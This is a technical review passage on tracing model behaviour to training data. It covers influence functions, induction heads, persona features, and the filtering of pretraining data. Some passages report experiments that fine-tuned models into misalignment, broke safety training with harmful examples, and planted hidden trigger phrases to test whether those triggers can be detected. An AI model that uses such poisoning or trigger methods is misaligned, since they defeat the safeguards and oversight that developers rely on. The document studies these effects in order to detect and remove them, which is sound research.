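Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, keeping the official data order and saving checkpoints more often. For each model, they chose a window around the jump, starting when the score rises above its initial level of about 0.1 and ending when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. For the smallest model, the window covered steps 1,000 to 1,999, or 1.02 million sequences. They scored every sequence in the window with an influence function restricted to the head's parameters.

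Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sequences by blocking their gradients, which delayed or weakened the heads. When they inserted extra copies of these sequences just before or during the window (100,000 copies at step 900 in the smallest model), the heads formed sooner. Inserting equally many random sequences made little difference. Deletion also delayed or weakened previous-token heads, and duplication made them form sooner.

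Chen and colleagues tested whether the sequences worked merely because they contain repeated phrases. They built a stricter control with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and a similar domain and entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). The high-scoring sequences still had a larger effect, so the influence scores reflect something that a simple search for repetition would have missed.

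Most of these sequences were code, markup or junk, including XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, database rows and a line that repeats "Aczg". This makes sense because the best way to predict the next token in such text is often to copy it from earlier on. Chen and colleagues then had a language model extract about 900 templates from the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences and write scripts to generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10% to 16%, depending on model size. Templates from the 14-million-parameter model worked better on the largest model than its own did (a gain of 9.8% compared with 2.6%). A developer might therefore be able to identify useful data with a much smaller model, at least for a mechanism this simple.

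#### No small set was indispensable

The induction heads still reached about their usual strength after the deletion, apparently because no particular sequences are essential. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence, but high-scoring sequences were spread evenly through training. When the team replaced those in a 100-step period with high-scoring sequences from earlier or later, the replacements also worked. The induction score also kept rising when the team blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences. They conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation, and that high-scoring sequences mainly make them form sooner.

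I would not stretch this to mean that the kind of text is unimportant.

The deletion applied only during the window, and afterwards the model learned from repetitive text again. Blocking a random 95% of sequences removed repetitive and ordinary text alike, leaving about 50,000 sequences with the usual mixture of both. Neither experiment shows what would happen to a model that never saw repetitive text. A developer would probably have to remove a whole kind of text throughout training to prevent a feature from forming, because removing a list of documents from one period would at most delay it.

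Watching a single component can also be misleading. In the 160-million-parameter model, one intervention lowered a head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. Someone tracking only the first head would have thought the mechanism was disappearing, when it had partly moved to other heads. The same could happen with SAE features, since several can represent closely related personas.

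The interventions also affected the models' use of context, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Deletion weakened this ability and duplication improved it. They take this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context, but acknowledge possible hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could improve induction heads and learning from context independently.

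#### Larger models and SAE features

For OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring texts but did no retraining. These texts included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and lists of television episodes. They suggest that in larger models, repeated structure matters more than repeated tokens. This is plausible, but it is based on only a handful of examples.

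The evidence for SAE features is equally weak. For one feature in Pythia-70M, the texts with the highest influence scores contain LaTeX math notation, and for another they contain many line breaks. These texts match the features, but texts chosen only because they activate the features would too, so the match does not show that the high-scoring texts caused the features to form.

Persona features may also depend on data differently from induction heads. Induction heads copy from earlier text, which helps to predict almost any document, so nearly the whole corpus trains a model to form them. A feature for a villain's voice helps to predict a narrower range of text, which might make it easier to prevent by filtering. A feature for sarcasm may be harder to prevent this way because sarcasm appears in writing on every subject.

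### Estimating the response to a shift in the data

Retraining can be avoided altogether if an estimate will do. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate how a part of the model would respond if the training mixture contained slightly more of one kind of text, such as code or legal documents. They call this response a susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

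Researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model and compute the covariance between $\phi$ and $\Delta L$, which measures whether the two rise together across those versions. Here $\phi$ is the rise in the loss on ordinary data when only the chosen component's weights change, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the added text minus the loss on the ordinary mixture.

The same calculation works for a single token in its context. Suppose three altered versions have $\phi$ values of 0, 1 and 2, and the token's loss relative to the average is 0, 0.5 and 1. The covariance is $\tfrac13$, so the susceptibility is about −0.33. Damage to the component makes the token harder to predict, which suggests that the component normally helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token less likely. (In practice, Baker and colleagues interpret these signs after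 subtracting each component's average.)

They applied the method to a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern separated the heads of the known induction circuit from the other heads, and in the data it separated repeated sequences from word endings. It explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it appeared in all four models trained with different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be noise.

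The susceptibility is a Bayesian form of the influence score when $\phi$ is the loss on a test text and the data shift is one extra example. The definition allows other choices of $\phi$, so a researcher could presumably use the average activation of a persona feature and avoid approximating the Hessian. Baker and colleagues did not try this.

A susceptibility describes how the trained model would respond to new data, which may differ from what originally formed the component. Its accuracy depends on how well the altered models are sampled, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. Each component needs its own samples, so searching thousands of components would be slow.

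A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities. It found responses to hundreds of patterns, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. It also found similar structure in larger models. The patterns it found are much simpler than a character trait.

### Searching for the documents behind a persona

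Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for the text that most activates each of 23 persona features. The documents came from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, with equal numbers from 24 topics. For each feature, they ranked the documents by its average activation over all the tokens in a document. The search took about eight days for Gemma 3 27B.

The top documents for some features had an obvious theme. Fan pages about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence all ranked highly. Features for sarcasm were harder to categorize by topic because their top documents shared a mocking tone but covered many subjects. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, so a topic filter would miss most of the text that activates them.

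Because Vetter and colleagues sampled every topic equally, their results don't show how much each topic contributes in a real corpus. A rare topic could activate a feature strongly but supply only a small part of the text that a model learns the feature from.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, using a generic request such as "Tell me about this" as the prompt. Of the 23 features, 21 rose, and eight of those were among the 200 features that rose most. The researchers report no comparable test with random documents, so part of the rise could come from training a chat model on any web text.

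#### Human-written text and synthetic pairs

A feature's activation can rise without making the model misbehave, so Vetter and colleagues also tested for misalignment. For three features, they took the top 50,000 documents and used Llama 3.1 8B to score them for quality and harmful content. The model also wrote a prompt that each document could plausibly answer. After a second round of scoring, they kept 1,000 prompt-document pairs per feature and made two versions. In one, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the document but preserved its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and response.

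The table shows the results for 1,000 training pairs at the higher learning rate, with random documents for comparison.

| Training text | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top documents | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Human-written, random documents | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
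| Synthetic, from top documents | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic, from random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. In runs with incoherence below 10%, at most 0.83% of answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs produced more misalignment with far less incoherence. After Gemma 2 was trained on pairs derived from Gemma 3's top documents, 10.83% of its answers were misaligned, so the effect does not depend on a peculiarity of one model's feature.

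Synthetic pairs from random documents also produced some misalignment, so the format or the machine-written phrasing explains part of the effect. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the top documents as with the random ones (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). Vetter and colleagues warn against taking this interval too literally, because the answers come from only eight questions, with one fine-tuned model per setting. Only one of the four comparisons was significant on its own.

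The comparison has another weakness. Vetter and colleagues selected the top documents first by feature activation and then by how harmful a language model judged them to be. They sampled only 1,100 random documents and used all of them, without selecting for harmful content. The difference between 10.42% and 3.96% may therefore be due as much to the language model's selection as to the feature. A fairer control would start with 50,000 random documents and apply the same judge.

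#### Why a match is not an origin

Even with a perfect control, these experiments would not show where the features came from, because Dolma 3 is only a stand-in for the four models' unpublished pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues expect the corpora to be similar because all draw heavily on web crawls.

The more basic problem is that the link is correlational. A feature for villains will activate on villain stories whichever texts formed it. The kind of text a feature responds to is a reasonable clue to its origin, but other kinds could have contributed without activating it strongly. The induction-head experiments show that contributing text can be hard to guess, since few people would have expected junk strings to help a model learn to use context.

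### Removing a whole topic from pretraining

Filtering by topic is the closest researchers have come to the direct test at a realistic scale. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged in the later part of training. Filtering with both the blocklist and the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

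The filtered models knew much less about the topic, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted fine-tuning on the removed topic for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas existing safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. This slow recovery suggests that much of the knowledge never formed, since a short fine-tuning run should have restored knowledge that was still in the model but hard to access.

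But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, presumably because they had learned enough general biology to interpret it. By analogy, a model never trained on text about villains might still play one convincingly from a description, using what it had learned about anger, deceit and power.

Tice and colleagues used a similar filter to target a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. Their filter removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which together made up 9.3% of pretraining documents. They trained two more models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the training data, about AI systems that behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).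 They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The table shows the results before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

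Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. Filtering strengthened this preference, and adding good examples strengthened it much more. The bad examples made no difference on the held-out questions, so the evidence that they cause general misbehaviour is weaker. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so their error bars show how much the results vary with prompt wording, but not how much they would vary if the models were retrained.

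After identical post-training, the model trained with good examples was still more aligned than the unfiltered one. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If that is right, removing every document that contributes to a harmful feature could make the behaviour harder to correct later.

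#### What topic filtering leaves open about features

Neither study reports which internal features the filtering changed. In Tice and colleagues' filtered model, a feature for malicious AI may never have formed, or it may equally have formed from stories about human villains, without a strong link to AI assistants. Either outcome would lower the misalignment score, but in the second case a small amount of bad fine-tuning data might restore the link.

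They found that adding the good examples only during the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. This points towards linking, because if most features form well before that stage, as they did in Ge and colleagues' Pythia models, the late documents probably had more effect on how the model used its existing features than on which features it had.

Researchers could test this without another pretraining run, because both groups have released their models. They could train a crosscoder on the filtered and unfiltered versions, look for persona features found in only one, and fine-tune both on the same bad advice. Attributing a missing feature to the filter would be harder, since two models can differ by chance. That would require at least one more model, pretrained with an equally large random set of documents removed.

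## Whether influence scores predict what retraining does

Developers use influence scores in place of retraining, so it matters whether the scores match what retraining would show. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that the two often disagree in neural networks, and called influence functions fragile. Later work has explained much of the disagreement, and some newer methods nearly remove it in small tests by using the whole training run instead of only the finished model.

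### What the formula estimates when training stops early

The influence formula can be badly wrong away from a minimum of the loss. In a direction where the curvature is −0.1, dividing by the curvature reverses the estimated movement and makes it ten times as long as the gradient. In a flat direction, the curvature is zero and the formula is undefined. The damped Gauss-Newton version avoids both problems, but its estimate in a flat direction is the gradient divided by the damping constant $\lambda$, so reducing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the estimate a hundred times larger with the same data.

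Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the original initial parameters, whereas the formula describes small movements away from the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, so the two can end up in different places.
2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
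3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Training further without the example then changes the model partly because it has trained for longer.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight to a full deletion.
5. Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The first three sources of disagreement were the largest in all the networks studied. In most, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Stronger damping reduced the last two errors but widened the second gap, so no damping strength $\lambda$ removes the disagreement.

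Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the damped formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, and the same sign for $\varepsilon$ as before, it is

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

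$D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on training example $i$ has moved from its prediction at $\theta^s$. With $\varepsilon = -1/N$, the solution is a model that has partly unlearned $z$ while keeping its other predictions and staying close to its old parameters. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\theta^s$ is the minimum by construction, so it doesn't matter that training stopped early.

To compare the two targets, they trained image classifiers on a tenth of the MNIST digits, deleted one random example and retrained, repeating this 20 times for each network. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in test loss.

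| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate, but the first column shows no sign of a relationship. For the study's only language model, a two-layer transformer, stopping training early contributed most to the disagreement.

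Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their language models, and Barez and colleagues present it as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance. This is a fair defence of using the scores to find relevant or mislabelled examples. It is less helpful to someone who wants to delete rows and retrain, because the PBRF describes a small adjustment to the finished model. Good agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is correct, but not whether training on the edited dataset would produce a better model.

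The gap between influence scores and the results of retraining may be narrower in fine-tuning, because the original run and the retraining both start from the same pretrained checkpoint and the parameters move less from it. Bae and colleagues did not test this case.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the influence formula does not need a unique minimum. If gradient descent settles into any local minimum, with step sizes that shrink suitably, the true sensitivity of the parameters to an example's weight converges to the formula, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the true sensitivity and the formula reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component made almost no difference. The theorem explains why the formula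 can work for language models, but does not guarantee that it will, because their training stops well short of convergence.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Deleting one training example from a large dataset usually changes the model much less than random variation between runs does, so even a perfect influence formula would appear to fail many leave-one-out tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". In their view, a score should predict how the whole distribution of retrained models shifts, and detecting a small shift takes many runs.

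A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose identical fine-tuning runs vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ in how often the model misbehaves, and that removing some data lowers the rate by $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each side of the comparison needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If $\sigma$ is two percentage points, a fall of one point requires about 63 runs with the data and 63 without. For a fall of ten points, three of each should be enough. Tests on large groups of examples are therefore affordable in a way that tests on single rows are not.

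The change in a model's average prediction can also miss part of an example's effect. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. A safety team might care more about the second kind of example if its presence affects whether one training run in ten produces a harmful model.

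In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show that influence scores are also unstable across training runs. They trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. The same image received a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. A developer who deletes the top-ranked training examples after one run may therefore delete examples that another run would rank near the middle.

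Panda and colleagues instead treat influence as a hypothesis test. At many points in training, they compare the test example's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch, once with the suspect example included and once without it, which gives two distributions. The score $\mu$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as these distributions. To test the method, they added 50 subtly biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to an instruction dataset and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it. More than 60% of the Biden examples were in the top fifth of the new ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. Across three training runs, the new scores also varied 64% less relative to their size.

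This is good evidence, at a realistic model size, that accounting for noise makes a ranking more stable. It is weaker evidence about retraining, because Panda and colleagues measured how many planted rows each method found but did not retrain without the flagged rows to see whether the bias went away.

#### What one example did in a pretraining run

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single example directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using eight random seeds and four versions of the data. At step 200 of 9,536, three of the versions replaced one row in a batch of 256 with a text containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about a person who appears four times in the corpus, another was about an invented person, and the third was random characters. The fourth version left the batch unchanged. Models with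 the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

Fifty steps later, the models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than the models that had seen the other. The advantage was 0.039 nats (the unit of the training loss) for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and both advantages appeared in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect an advantage for either. The experiment could have detected an effect of 0.025 for the invented person, so that early advantage had almost certainly shrunk. For the real person, the detection limit was 0.079, so an advantage of the original size could have remained undetected.

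One row out of 2.4 million, seen once near the start of training, is about the weakest intervention possible. The effect of an example seen near the end of a short fine-tuning run has had less time to fade, and developers usually suspect hundreds of examples rather than one. The study still shows that an influence estimate depends on when it is made.

Speck and Shepard also found that, at the end of training, one of the clearest differences between a changed run and its unchanged counterpart was on a passage absent from the changed run's training data. They attribute this to drift common to all the changed runs. Any edit to the data slightly changes the course of training, so comparing a cleaned model only with the original can make an arbitrary edit look effective.

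### Redundant examples

Noise is no excuse when examples overlap, because then even an exact score for each one misleads. Suppose two examples teach a model the same thing, and a harmful feature's activation depends on their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ as

$$f = 1 - 10^{-(w_1+w_2)}.$$

With both examples in the data, the feature's activation is 0.99. With either one removed it is 0.90, and with both removed it is zero. Removing one example has little effect because the other produces nearly the same activation by itself. Each example's influence score is the derivative at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, which is 0.023. The sum of the two scores gives a predicted drop of 0.046 when both are removed, but the actual drop is 0.99. An unrelated third example with a constant effect of 0.05 would rank above both. A better approximation of the Hessian would not help, because 0.023 is the exact derivative.

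Rescoring after each round of removal helps somewhat. Once one of the two redundant examples is removed, the other's score rises tenfold, to 0.23. A developer who removes a batch, retrains and rescores may therefore find responsible examples that ranked too low the first time, if the first batch included some of the redundant examples.

In measurements on small networks, extrapolation also got worse with larger removals. When Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data for their MNIST perceptron, the error from straight-line extrapolation rose sharply, and so did the gap due to the starting point. Redundancy of this kind is likely wherever many examples express the same trait, as in OpenAI's bad-advice mixtures.

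### Following the whole training run

Most of the difficulties with early stopping disappear if the calculation tracks an example's effect through every training step. Let $r_t = d\theta_t/d\varepsilon$ be the sensitivity of the parameters at step $t$ to the weight of example $z$. Under plain gradient descent with batches of size $b$, differentiating the update gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

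where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that batch and the last term appears only when the batch contains $z$. The first term describes how later training changes the effect. In a direction where $\eta$ times the curvature is 0.01, each step removes 1% of it, so 61% is left after 50 steps and 0.7% after 500. Fading of this kind may be part of what Speck and Shepard observed, although their models used a more complicated optimiser.

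This approach is called unrolled differentiation. SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and three co-authors proposed in 2024, approximates the calculation to save computation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it exactly, working backwards:

1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, so that the run can be reproduced.
2. Take the gradient of the target $f$ with respect to the final parameters.
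3. Step backwards through training. At each step, record how much the weight of each example in the batch affected $f$, then carry the gradient back to the previous step.
4. Add up each example's contributions. To predict the effect of deleting a set, subtract the sum of its scores from $f$.

The usual test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the data each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values of $f$. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on instructions with a low-rank adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and another standard approximation did no better than guessing.

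The comparison somewhat disadvantages EK-FAC. The test fixes every random choice and so concerns one particular model, whereas approximations like EK-FAC at best predict the average over many training runs. MAGIC can also predict that average, but the developer has to repeat the whole calculation for several seeds.

In a follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories and retrained it on 300 random subsets for each removal size. MAGIC's LDS was 0.995 when they removed 1% of the passages and 0.996 at 5%. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Fine-tuning seems to be the easier case, which is encouraging because most safety debugging happens at that stage.

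MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and this must be repeated for every target. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried sharing the computation across 500 test passages. With 50 backward passes instead of 500, the LDS dropped to 0.39 at best, and with 100 it reached 0.55. Someone tracing a feature can avoid this problem, because the feature's average activation over a fixed set of texts is a single number and needs only one backward pass. For one target on the image classifier, MAGIC was even faster than EK-FAC.

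Another obstacle is that MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the gradient it computes. Many standard training setups are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand usually fix this, but the scores then don't cover what the model learned in those steps. The developer also needs the complete training pipeline, which rules out most models that somebody else trained.

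A high LDS is weaker evidence for debugging than it looks, because the test removes examples at random. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out both members of a given redundant pair only about once in 10,000 tries, so the test would almost never reveal the error in the example above. A developer instead removes the top-ranked examples, where similar ones cluster. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data at random, and a thorough clean-up could easily remove that much.

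### Tests against known sources

An influence score can at least identify the examples that taught the model something, even if it doesn't predict the numerical effect of retraining. Researchers have tested this by arranging the training data so that they know which examples those are.

#### Harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with low-rank adapters on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with harmless instructions. The mixed data raised the rate at which Llama complied with harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%, while harmless data alone left it below 1%, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible for the increase.

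They then used each method to identify the training examples that had caused a harmful answer. The results below are for a mixture with 230 harmless examples. "First" is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and "top 20" is the share of the harmful examples among the 20 highest-ranked.

| Method | Llama: first | Llama: top 20 | Mistral: first | Mistral: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients without a Hessian | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
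| LiSSA (iterative inverse Hessian) | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf (inverse Hessian for adapters) | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

A random ranking would put 8% of the harmful examples in the top 20, so the gradient methods were barely better than chance. They did much better when half the data was harmful, with top-ranked accuracies between 82.5% and 95%. Activation similarity clearly performed best, but for Mistral it missed most of the harmful examples even though it almost always ranked one first, so it can't be relied on to find all the examples that need deleting.

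Results were similar for hidden triggers. With one trigger phrase in the data, the gradient methods ranked a matching example first in 72% to 82% of cases. With five different triggers, this fell to between 16% and 43%, while activation similarity stayed above 95%.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that training had not clearly converged, which agrees with Bae and colleagues. Another is that when the Hessian has low rank, damping makes its inverse nearly a multiple of the identity, so the curvature correction has almost no effect. Consistent with this, LiSSA gave almost the same results as using no Hessian. The low-rank explanation is less convincing as a general argument, because training gradients are large in the few directions with high curvature. In a direction with a curvature of 10 and a damping of 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 0.099, while the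 identity approximation multiplies it by 10.

Their third and most fundamental explanation is that parameter changes do not track behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters equally far, although only the harmful data broke its safety training. The distance parameters move does indeed fail to track behaviour, and Speck and Shepard found the same for a single example. Their changed models ended up 44% as far from their counterparts as models with different seeds were from each other, yet behaved almost identically. But an influence score also uses the direction of movement, through the gradient of $f$, and two movements of equal length can affect $f$ quite differently.

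The study did not include EK-FAC, so its negative result applies only to the three approximations it tested, at 7 billion parameters. It also measured recognition of harmful text more than contribution to harmful behaviour, and Paulo and colleagues' comparison with WildGuard showed that the two can differ. Li and colleagues did retrain models in one further experiment, fine-tuning them on the subsets that each method selected as most influential for three harmless tasks. On emotion labelling and grammar, the subsets chosen by activation similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence. On arithmetic problems, all the methods did about equally well.

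#### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish the right answer. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained each again without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They tested four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. One pattern concerns words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). Given pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, the largest model preferred the correct one in 86% of pairs before filtering and 54% after, when guessing would give 50%. The model had evidently learned the pattern from the removed sentences.

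Next, they took test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, scored a sample of five million training sentences, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring ones had the property. With the best method, 86% of the top ten had it for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best figures were 35% with one corpus and 26% with another.

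Approximating the curvature with K-FAC worked best here on all four grammatical patterns, and ignoring curvature was consistently worst. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that curvature (the Hessian) hardly matters, perhaps because K-FAC is a better approximation or because pretraining differs from adapter fine-tuning.

These rankings rely on a contrast that a developer may not have. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one, which removes what the two have in common. For reflexives and for words such as "anymore", the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough. The nearest equivalent for a feature would be to subtract its activation on matched harmless texts. All the results come from a single seed.

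A low percentage does not necessarily mean that a score is wrong, because most of the highest-ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested whether such sentences matter with another removal experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it used corpora of at most about 100 million tokens and 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences outside the obvious category lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. The induction-head experiments provide similar evidence from models with up to 160 million parameters. At small scale, then, high scores identify text that affects what a model learns, including text that a person would not have picked.

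Removing the facts was harder than finding them. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Models can apparently guess many facts from related ones. If support for a harmful trait is spread as widely across the training data, deleting every text that expresses the trait would not be enough to remove it.

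#### Plain word search

BM25 is a decades-old search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no information about the model, yet it has beaten influence scores several times at finding the source of a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the earlier results. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know, and BM25 found the matching examples more reliably than either a gradient method or a comparison of embeddings. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar, an influence method built for pretraining data. When Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

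In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, BM25 was perfect on reflexives, where it only has to look for words such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest. It also did worse on facts, partly because the contrast removed one of the two names from the query. It improved substantially without the contrast.

These tests score methods on finding documents that state a fact, which may not be the documents that taught it to the model. About two thirds of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for facts in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Some of these sentences probably helped the model guess the fact. Others look like artefacts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly because normalising the gradients gives extra weight to each word in a very short text.

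### When the target is a feature

An influence score for a feature uses the same parameter change $d\theta/d\varepsilon$ as one for an answer, multiplied by the feature's gradient. Early stopping, flat directions and damping all affect that parameter change, so these criticisms apply in full to feature scores, as does the defence. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped formula to weight the examples from which it builds steering directions, and argues that the curvature correction favours examples specific to a concept over those that disturb the model in general.

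Redundancy could be less of a problem for a feature than for behaviour. In OpenAI's mixtures, the toxic persona feature rose substantially at a share of bad data too low to make the model misbehave. At that share, an example's influence on the misbehaviour would be close to zero, but its influence on the feature could be measurable. At higher shares the feature might level off, and the scores of redundant examples would then shrink as they do for behaviour. Measuring the feature at several shares of bad data would show where this happens.

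Training noise is probably smaller as well, because a feature's activation is an average over many texts, but the tests described here did not measure this noise. Speck and Shepard came closest by comparing whole layers of activations between changed and unchanged models. They found that the content of the inserted passage made no detectable difference at any layer, but such a broad comparison could easily miss a change along one direction.

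Their models also show a problem specific to features. Two models trained from different seeds had layers with very similar overall structure, but the typical cosine between their raw activations on the same text was practically zero. They represented much the same information along different axes. A persona direction taken from one pretraining run is therefore meaningless in a model pretrained from another seed, and the developer would have to find the feature again before measuring it. Models that shared their initial parameters had cosines between 0.82 and 0.96, so a direction should mostly survive fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint, though measuring the behaviour too is still safer.

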